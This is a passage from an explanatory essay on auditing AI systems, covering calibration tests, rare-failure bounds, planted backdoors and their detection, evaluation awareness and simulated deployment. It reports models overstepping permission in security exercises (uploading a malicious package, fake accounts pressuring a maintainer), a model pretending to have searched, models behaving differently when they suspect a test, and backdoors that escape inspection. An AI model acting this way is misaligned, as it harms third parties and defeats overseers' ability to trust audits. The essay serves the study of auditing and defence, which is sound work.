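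If S(p) is zero for some p, she forecasts that p. If S is positive everywhere, she forecasts 1, and if it is negative everywhere, she forecasts 0. One of these cases always holds, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. In each case, S(p) · (y − p) is at most 0 for both outcomes.

Each day, the sum of the squares of the totals changes by 2 · S(p) · (y − p), which is never positive, plus at most N. After T days the sum is at most N · T, so no total is larger than √(NT), and the average error on each test is at most √(N/T). With 100 tests and a million forecasts, that bound is 0.01. The forecaster can do this without randomizing because the hostile Nature that defeats every fixed rule for exact calibration exploits a jump at 50%, and continuous weights have no jumps.

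*Defensive Generation* extends the method to outcomes with many possible values and to some infinite classes of tests. Each forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. After T forecasts, the average advantage of any test in the class shrinks like 1/√T, however the outcomes are chosen. Chance alone would produce advantages of about this size even if the outcomes were drawn from the announced distributions. The computation per forecast grows logarithmically with the number of forecasts already made.

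One of the paper's examples is daily rainfall in all 50 American states. The forecasts pass tests of each state's average rainfall and of the correlation between any two states, such as whether a storm that hits Massachusetts also hits Rhode Island. But each day's forecast is a distribution over only 51 possible rainfall maps. A tester who checked whether the actual map was one of the 51 would catch the forecaster almost at once, but the class of tests includes only those based on averages and on products of two states' rainfall.

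### Paying for knowledge or using forecasts

These results are a problem for a buyer who wants to know whether a forecaster has any insight. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a contract in which the buyer pays for a theory and the seller pays a fine if a test rejects it. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to the seller, the fine is 1,000, and the test rejects a correct theory 1% of the time. An informed seller expects to gain 90. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant seller can expect about as much whatever the outcomes turn out to be, so both will accept the contract. If the test is not manipulable, the ignorant seller's worst case can be an expected loss of about 890. A seller who judges by the worst case will decline, but one more willing to take risks may still accept.

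Comparing several forecasters helps only if one of them is informed. Foster and Vohra's survey describes tests that can then identify the informed one. But *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) proves that if all the forecasters are ignorant, they can independently produce forecasts that are likely to pass.

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has less reason to worry. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average loss from acting on them matches the loss they imply, however the forecaster arrived at them. Defensive forecasting can nearly achieve this without any assumption about the weather, at least for decisions that change gradually with the forecast. The forecaster also starts out ignorant but learns patterns by trying to pass the tests. If it always rains after two dry days, and one of the tests covers those days, her forecasts for them must approach 100% on average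 for her to pass.

The value of passing the tests depends on which patterns they can detect and on whether the forecaster keeps seeing new outcomes. Foster and Vohra point out that calibration is a property of the past. At some distant date, the forecasts made by then will agree with the outcomes seen by then. Merging, a stronger property, requires the forecaster's probabilities for the future to become correct, and calibration against a countable list of rules doesn't guarantee it. A user who acts on each day's forecast while the forecaster keeps correcting herself may need only calibration. But a good record of daily forecasts is no evidence that she can forecast ten years ahead.

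## Can a limited audit rule out a hidden flaw?

A model that fails on one input in a billion can pass nearly every statistical test described so far. The flaw adds at most one in a billion to the advantage of a test that examines one random input, which is one ten-millionth of a tolerance of 0.01. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures if more than a billion people run AI agents at once.

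### What a clean record shows

Suppose an auditor runs n random trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. Any failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. A bound of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

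Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered control programs that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. The mean time to failure is then about ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the bug record of one experimental program and found that it would need 23 repairs to become this reliable, and that the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

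Language models don't have to run in real time. Three billion answers of 1,000 tokens each come to three trillion tokens, which is expensive but possible. A person or program also has to judge every answer, and a judge that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. The trials must also resemble real use, and they don't if the model can recognise tests or if a user supplies the bad input on purpose.

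Importance sampling needs far fewer trials. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer to a prompt with probability one in a billion, and the auditor builds an altered model that gives it with probability one in a thousand. In 10,000 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about ten times. The auditor counts each appearance as a millionth of one, because the original model is a million times less likely to produce the answer, and divides the total by 10,000 to get an estimate of about one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. It samples from the original and repeatedly shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem, from the model's internal activity, likely to end in failure.

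These methods need some sign that a failure is getting closer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches over inputs, often finds none that trigger the rarest failures and then estimates their probability as zero. A deliberately hidden flaw may give no sign at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a planted flaw that no efficient inspection can find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) similarly proves that, for some language models, no input filter much more efficient than the model can reliably reject the prompts that lead to harmful output.

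### Catching a flaw when someone uses it

A defender who can't find a flaw by inspecting the model may still recognise the trigger, the input that sets the flaw off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game between an attacker who plants the flaw and a defender.

1. The planter chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean yes-or-no function f from a stated class.
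2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The planter chooses a flawed function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f\* and the trigger. He has to say which.

The defender is a test with access to the code. The flaw's rarity doesn't reduce the defender's advantage, because one of the two worlds the defender must tell apart always contains the trigger.

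It matters that the planter must choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose the class contains every function that outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and all inputs are equally likely. A planter who saw the trigger first could pick the function that outputs 1 there, and then let f\* output 1 at some other random place. In both worlds the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so he could only guess. Under the actual rules, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so the flawed function must output 1 there. The defender then wins almost every time by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1.

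A defender with unlimited computing power can handle any class whose VC dimension d, the measure of size from the discussion of multicalibration, is small compared with 1/ε. He draws a batch of random inputs, labels them with the function he received, learns a new function from these examples and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. The batch is small enough that it probably contains no input whose answer the planter changed. He repeats this with many batches and flags the suspicious input if most of the new functions disagree with the original on it. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, batches of about 200,000 examples let him win at least 98% of the time.

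Rarity makes a flaw harder to find with random trials, but here it helps the defender. A planter who may change only a few inputs needs a function that departs from its general pattern on those inputs, and relearning smooths out such departures. She can avoid this if ε is as large as 1/d. She spreads the inputs evenly over d points that the class can label in every possible way, then changes the label of one. The other d − 1 labels provide no information about the correct label for that point. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the theorem protects them only against extremely rare flaws. A monitor built this way would also raise many false alarms. Half of all rounds in the game contain a trigger, but if only one input in a million contains one and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there are about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

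The voting defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that it becomes efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But some classes are easier to defend than to learn, as decision trees illustrate.

A decision tree makes yes-or-no checks on the input, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf that is k checks deep with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A tree with at most 1,000 leaves therefore makes more than 20 checks on less than 0.05% of inputs. Suppose the clean tree and the flawed tree each make at most 20 checks on the trigger. Every input with the same results on those checks reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. Since the trees disagree on the trigger, they disagree on all such inputs, which make up at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs, or about one in 1.1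 trillion. If ε is below that, at least one of the trees must make more than 20 checks on the trigger. The clean tree almost never does, because the trigger is random, so the flawed tree nearly always does.

The defender can therefore flag any input that takes more than 20 questions, and he errs less than 0.05% of the time. He needs no examples and evaluates the tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function computed its answer. They have few other examples. The most obvious extension is to Boolean formulas, where a defender might look for logic gates with unusual inputs, but they describe how someone can write a flawed formula so that each possible input pattern at each gate occurs for at least one in eight random inputs.

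For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and, half the time, the trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. The result depends on what the defender knows about the model's origin. In the proof's example, a defender with the secret key that the planter used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger.

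Christiano and colleagues hope this will help with the different problem of an AI system that learns to cooperate during training but not when certain cues are missing. Nobody draws a random trigger in that case, and a defense that relearns the function may also relearn the bad behavior. But the developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

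### Removing a flaw without finding it

Some methods remove planted flaws without detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare these methods to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The methods rely on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets one work out the answer to any question from the answers to random questions.

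Suppose the correct answer is always the remainder when a fixed multiple of the input is divided by 101. The defender knows this but doesn't know that the multiple is 7. The model he received is right on every input except 5, where the planter made it output 0 instead of 35. To get the answer for 5, he picks a random number, say 60, and runs the model on 60 and on 5 + 60 = 65. It outputs 16 and 51, and the difference is 35, the correct answer. This works because the correct function f is linear, so f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for every u.

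Each of the two questions is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, whichever input the planter targeted. The method fails only if one of them is 5, which has a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. Taking the majority answer from eleven attempts reduces the chance of a wrong answer to less than one in 30 million. The defender never learns whether the model had a flaw or where it was.

With real-valued inputs, x + u may lie outside the range on which the model is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through x, each of which, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the range. They then fit a line to the model's answers at those points and extend it to x. The method needs no new labelled data, whereas relearning a linear function of n variables takes at least about n examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 variables,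 the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs for the method to guarantee answers accurate to within 1. For polynomials of degree k, the errors grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, which is roughly 700 million for 100 variables and degree 3.

The strongest result concerns functions of yes-or-no attributes that are weighted sums of parities, where no weight is too small. A parity depends only on whether an odd number of certain attributes are present. The defender queries the model to find which parities matter, and a planter who may change only a few answers can't alter that list. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh labelled data, so almost nothing in the new model depends on the old one.

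The method covers shallow decision trees and functions of a few attributes. It takes polynomial time when the depth or the number of relevant attributes is about log n, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples alone. The theorem applies only if the suspect model is very accurate. With 100 attributes, the model can err on at most about three inputs in a million.

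These guarantees assume nothing about the planter's methods. The defender can check the model's overall accuracy on random examples, but he has to assume that the correct answers have the right structure and that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Without such assumptions, removing the flaw takes at least as much work as relearning the task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answer to one question gives no information about any other, so querying it helps no more than collecting random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which shows that queries give no general advantage to a learner who must handle every distribution of inputs. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for recognising photographs or answering medical questions.

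### Showing a leak and ruling one out

If a model reveals a secret in response to some prompt, anyone who has the prompt can run it and check. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares this check with proving that no prompt of limited length reveals the secret. For models in general, deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. If every safe model had a short proof of its safety that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

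These results need no cryptographic assumption, but they don't apply to every type of model. Feng and Stiller describe simplified language models that first combine only nearby tokens and then pool information across the whole prompt once. For these models, an algorithm can certify safety in polynomial time without trying every prompt. With a second round of this pooling, certification becomes co-NP-complete again. A developer can also guarantee safety by design, with a trusted filter that replaces every output it recognises as a leak. The impossibility result for filters doesn't rule this out, because it concerns filters that see only the prompt.

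Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search misses. They trained two Qwen3 language models on fictitious secrets and, to varying degrees, to refuse requests for them. They ran all 4,096 prompts from a fixed template on each of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, and 30 of the combinations leaked at least once. An auditor who tried 256 random prompts on each would miss every leak in about 41% of those 30 cases. When only one prompt leaks, the auditor would miss it 94% of the time with 256 random prompts, and would need 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it. If none of the 256 prompts leaks, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 do, close to the limit of 48 given by the rule of three.

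Even the complete check covered only those prompts and one way of running the model. When Feng and Stiller ran prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, one more combination leaked, on a single prompt. A separate search with other prompts extracted the same secret.

### Which assumption excludes the worst case?

An auditor who certifies that a particular model has no hidden flaw has to say which assumption rules out the worst case. The models in the impossibility results are arguably artificial. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their proof, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* concedes that its model may behave in contrived ways. This is a good reason not to expect such flaws in most models, but it does not rule them out in a particular one.

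Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines one such assumption, that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers reached the model only through the labels of its training examples. The planter's training procedure then takes labelled examples and produces a model that recognises triggers, so it is itself an algorithm for learning the rule. Therefore a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way, and a defender with as many labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure to reconstruct any rule that was planted.

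In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko tested an easy and a hard type of secret rule for sequences of 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the planted models recognised triggers for the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. In three published attacks, the defender's accuracy was again close to the planter's, averaging 80% to 88% for the defender and 79% to 90% for the planter.

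A defender who has never seen a trigger has no examples and must find some. Kaneko tested an existing method that searches for triggers using only the model and the bad response. The examples it found were good enough when a trigger consisted of one or two secret strings, but when a trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed with up to 10,000 examples. The search was also given the bad response, which an auditor often won't know.

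Kaneko's assumption excludes anyone who plants a flaw by editing the weights directly, tampering with the random choices made during training, or tailoring the training inputs to a secret key. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method like these. The finished weights may not show how they were produced, so an auditor who relies on the assumption needs records of the training or has to trust whoever carried it out.

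## What if the model can tell the audit from real use?

A language model under audit is also an observer, since it may be able to tell from its inputs whether it is being audited or in real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that has it can behave differently in the two settings, so a clean audit reveals more about real use when the model has less of it.

### How far failure rates can differ

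The definition of advantage gives a simple bound, which is an inference drawn here and not a published theorem. Take the procedure that gives the model an input, lets it respond, and outputs 1 if the model misbehaves. This is a test like any other, and its advantage is the difference between the model's failure rates in the two settings. If no test that the model can compute separates audit inputs from real ones with an advantage above δ, then

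| failure rate in use − failure rate in the audit | ≤ δ.

The class of tests must include the model's own computation and the rule for identifying misbehavior. That rule can depend only on what the model receives and does. For example, it can be "uploads a malicious package" but not "harms a real company", because the same upload harms nobody in a simulation. When the model is an agent that takes many steps, the test consists of its whole interaction with its environment. An agent can choose actions that help it find out whether it is being audited, such as looking up who owns a web address, so δ must account for whatever it could learn that way.

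Suppose δ is 0.3 and the audit finds a failure rate of 0.1%. The bound then allows a failure rate of up to 30.1% in use. A model could come close to that if it recognized 30% of real inputs as certainly real, perhaps from years of edits in a private codebase, and misbehaved on exactly those. The measured 0.1% is therefore nearly worthless unless δ is also around 0.001. Checking even one test for an advantage that small can take about a million inputs. By the hybrid argument, small advantages can also add up if the model keeps notes between conversations.

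A δ of 0.3 can also be almost harmless. Suppose 70% of the audit consists of inputs drawn as real ones are, and the other 30% are obvious tests. Even if the model never fails on the obvious tests, a measured failure rate of 0.1% means a failure rate in use of at most 0.1% / 0.7, or about 0.14%. The obvious tests waste effort, but the danger comes from real inputs the model can recognize as real. More generally, if every kind of input is at most c times as common in use as in the audit, the failure rate in use is at most c times the measured rate. An auditor who knows only δ can't tell which of these situations applies.

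### How well models recognize evaluations

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. It uses 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. A judge model reads a transcript and answers up to five closed questions, such as whether the output is more likely to reach a user or to be scored. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. Li and colleagues chose each judge's questions from a pool of 20, taking the combination that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts.

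They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Asking about evaluations may make a judge more suspicious of every transcript, but if all the scores rise equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same.

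The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

These scores can be converted into advantages. Let J be the largest advantage of any test that outputs 1 when the score is above some threshold. A threshold that flags a fraction f of deployment transcripts flags at most f + J of the evaluations, and never more than all of them. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second fraction against the first, and the part of the unit square above this limit is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − J. Hence

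AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2,

J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

An AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies an advantage of at least 0.31, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53. On these transcripts, even the weakest judges have an advantage greater than the δ of 0.3 in the example above.

These scores are only a lower bound on δ, because δ is the largest advantage of any test the model can compute, and a few questions make up only one such test. Better questions can reveal more. Li and colleagues found that using the same fixed questions for every judge lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts as evaluations when asked one question, and more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked another. A judge might also answer dishonestly, which nobody has tested. When Li and colleagues call their scores an upper bound, they mean a bound on what a model would notice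 without being asked, not on δ.

The figures of 0.31 and 0.53 are also specific to this collection of transcripts. The deployment transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. All the judges rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those by other models, and the AUROCs above are not corrected for this. The judges also read finished transcripts, whereas a model at work has to act before the transcript is complete.

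An ability to tell the settings apart does not prove that behavior changes. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs in both settings has the same failure rate in each, even if it always knows which one it is in. But there is evidence that awareness can matter. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity linked to awareness and thereby changed safety-relevant behavior. Some of these appear in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

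Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. They also cite the card for Claude Mythos Preview for the point that a model may recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly shows that models don't always put all their thinking into words.

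### Replaying real conversations

One way to make δ smaller is to build the audit from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next response. Another model then grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

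Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated in three settings: production traffic, simulated deployment and traditional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 predicted whether each transcript came from an evaluation. Monitors also checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming," or reasoning about how its work is overseen. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates, which gives the upper limits in the last column.

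| Sign of awareness | Traditional alignment evaluations | Production traffic | Simulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector guesses "evaluation" | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | at most 14% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | at most 0.05% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% | at most 0.31% |

The two signs in the model's reasoning were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment evaluations than in production. The detector also flagged nearly all the ordinary coding and mathematics tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

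The detector's advantage is at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93, for traditional evaluations and at most about 0.09 for simulated deployment. That is a large improvement, but it applies to one detector, and other tests might have a larger advantage. Even a δ of 0.09 would be far too large to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

Developers can also check simulated deployment more directly, by comparing its forecasts with what happens after release. For misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehavior where they could be compared with an older method that uses deliberately difficult prompts, they were right 92% of the time and the older method 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the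 previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking," in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation software and the production system, not to the model's awareness of being tested. The rates differ by only 0.000335, so a δ too small for any current benchmark to detect would still allow a 21-fold error.

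Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate the responses of these tools. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same coding session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only network services. However, the agent in the simulation was the newer GPT-5.5, and a more capable model may detect a simulation that GPT-5.4 can't.

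Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat contains ordinary chats, so the result doesn't show that public data would work for agents.

### When the task gives the test away

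Replays cover only situations that have already occurred. Auditors also want to know what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had in real use, such as a chance to sabotage AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might recognize a test. The environment may look artificial, for instance because a tool gives implausible responses, or the task itself may be unlike anything the model does in real use.

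To isolate the first reason, they summarized tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran the same tasks in a simulated version of it. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. A true accuracy of 62% still implies, by the hybrid argument, an advantage of at least 0.12 on single transcripts. An accuracy well below 50% would also imply an advantage, since reversing the answers would make most of them right.

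Even in the improved environment, the sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognize as tests. The models' outputs often mentioned that the task was sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues note that this may be unavoidable, but that it would do less harm if such tasks were just as common in real use, because the model would then be just as likely to classify real tasks as tests. The relevant comparison is between simulated and real opportunities for sabotage, but nobody has a collection of real ones.

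Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. When it could reason first, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test unprompted in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Their software can also rewind a conversation and try another approach when a model says it suspects a test. This makes the final transcripts look more natural, but it may also favor transcripts in which the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

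In tests of newer Claude models, AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. When researchers placed the models partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI lists growing evaluation awareness among its reasons for caution about these results.

### Mistaking real use for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

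In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning parts of the session with changes. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool responses without the earlier history, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When researchers made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model may therefore have enough information to tell the settings apart and still behave the same way in both, so similar behavior does not prove that δ is small.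 The model's stated beliefs can also mislead others. A monitoring program flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission than to evidence that its target was real. It recognized the target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business only lowered the rate to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden lowered it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. An audit that looks entirely real can therefore still give the wrong result if its rules about permission are clearer or vaguer than those in actual use.

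Anthropic later built a simulated version of these exercises, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model's reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. This time they were fake, so the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic also cautions that its automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, and that nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use.

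An auditor who argues that a simulation was convincing must also count the harmful actions the model took in it, even if the model believed they were harmless. The bound on failure rates limits how far the rate in real use can fall below the rate in the audit, as well as how far it can rise above it. If a model can't distinguish a simulated network from a real one, it will attack real networks of that kind about as often as simulated ones.

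In a separate incident in July 2026, AISI had deliberately given models internet access for a security challenge. According to AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and was responsible for 9 of the 10 cases. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

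Newer models have behaved better in tests. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could explain a good test score. Anthropic's simulated exercises give some support to the training explanation, since the newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm even when they did conclude this. But this evidence again relies on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

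### Realistic tests without real victims

The most realistic test of an agent would let it act on real systems, where it could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. AISI no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of its security tests. Simulated networks avoid this danger but can give the model new clues that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, a language model writes the messages that supposedly come from people, and the style can reveal this.

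Telling a model that it is in a simulation creates another difference from ordinary use, because the test then measures how often the model fails when it has been told that nothing is real. Anthropic suggests that training may add to the problem, since many training environments are simulations and models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises to its tests, and it now also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks, where models earn a reward only by stopping.

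An auditor also has to recheck realism for each new model, because the class of tests that matters grows with the model's abilities. Replayed conversations are a useful standard of comparison for common tasks, but they help less when a new model can use tools that earlier ones lacked, because no earlier conversation shows what people will ask it to do with those tools.

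## What would an audit standard written in these terms look like?

Under a standard based on indistinguishability, nobody could certify a system simply as "fair" or "safe." The auditor would have to complete a claim with seven entries:

1. the system version, meaning the exact model together with the instructions, filters and other software around it
2. the two worlds under comparison
3. the class of tests
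4. the access that tests have to the system
5. the tolerance
6. the sample, with its size, its source and the period it covers
7. the search, meaning who looked for a failing test, by what method, and with how much time and computing power.

The first five entries make up the claim that, for this version, no test in the class with this access distinguishes the two worlds with an advantage above the tolerance. The sample and the search are the evidence for that claim.

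The version of the model being tested is easy to overlook. Outside evaluators have often received only the final model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

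### A hospital score that is calibrated across listed groups

Suppose a hospital's risk score takes ten values and the claim covers 40 listed groups of patients. For each group, one world contains its patients with their actual outcomes, and the other contains the same patients with outcomes drawn from the scores. Each test takes the group, score and outcome as input, so sample access is enough. A test is defined by a group and a plus or minus sign for each of the ten values, so there are 2¹⁰ tests per group and 40,960 in all.

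Suppose the tolerance is an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1 in every group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 11,000 records from each group are enough to measure the advantages of all 40,960 tests to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The auditor can therefore certify the score if the measured ECE is at most 0.05 in every group. The search covers every test, because a program only has to compute the gap for each of the 400 combinations of group and score. The auditor can fill in every entry, provided that the developer didn't train the score on these records.

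### A chatbot that rarely gives dangerous help

Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million requests. One world contains the chatbot's actual answers, and the other contains those of an ideal chatbot that never gives dangerous help. The class has a single test, which outputs 1 when the answer to a request meets a written definition of dangerous help. The test never outputs 1 in the ideal world, so its advantage equals the actual chatbot's failure rate, and the tolerance is one in a million.

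By the 3/n rule, the auditor needs three million random requests without a failure. If the judge mistakenly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have about 300 false alarms to review. The requests should come from live traffic, which exists only after release. If the auditor uses a replay instead, the bound from the last section grows by whatever advantage the model has in recognizing the replay.

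This claim covers the usual mix of requests. The auditor needs a separate claim, closer to computational robustness, for users who search for a prompt that works. For example, the auditor could state that ten specialists with query access each searched for 200 hours and found none. This describes how much effort went into the failed search but doesn't give a failure rate.

### A model with no hidden aim

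The hospital eventually learns whether each patient survived. The auditor has no comparable outcome to show whether a model had a hidden aim, such as a goal that it pursues only when nobody is watching. A model may reveal such an aim by acting on it, but good behavior doesn't show that the model had none.

Tests of behavior cannot distinguish the model from an otherwise identical one that lacks the aim if the aim changes behavior only in situations the tests leave out. Both models then give the same answers, so every such test has an advantage of zero. Tests that read the weights might do better, but nobody has a second copy known to be free of the aim, and the results on planted backdoors show that inspecting the weights can fail too.

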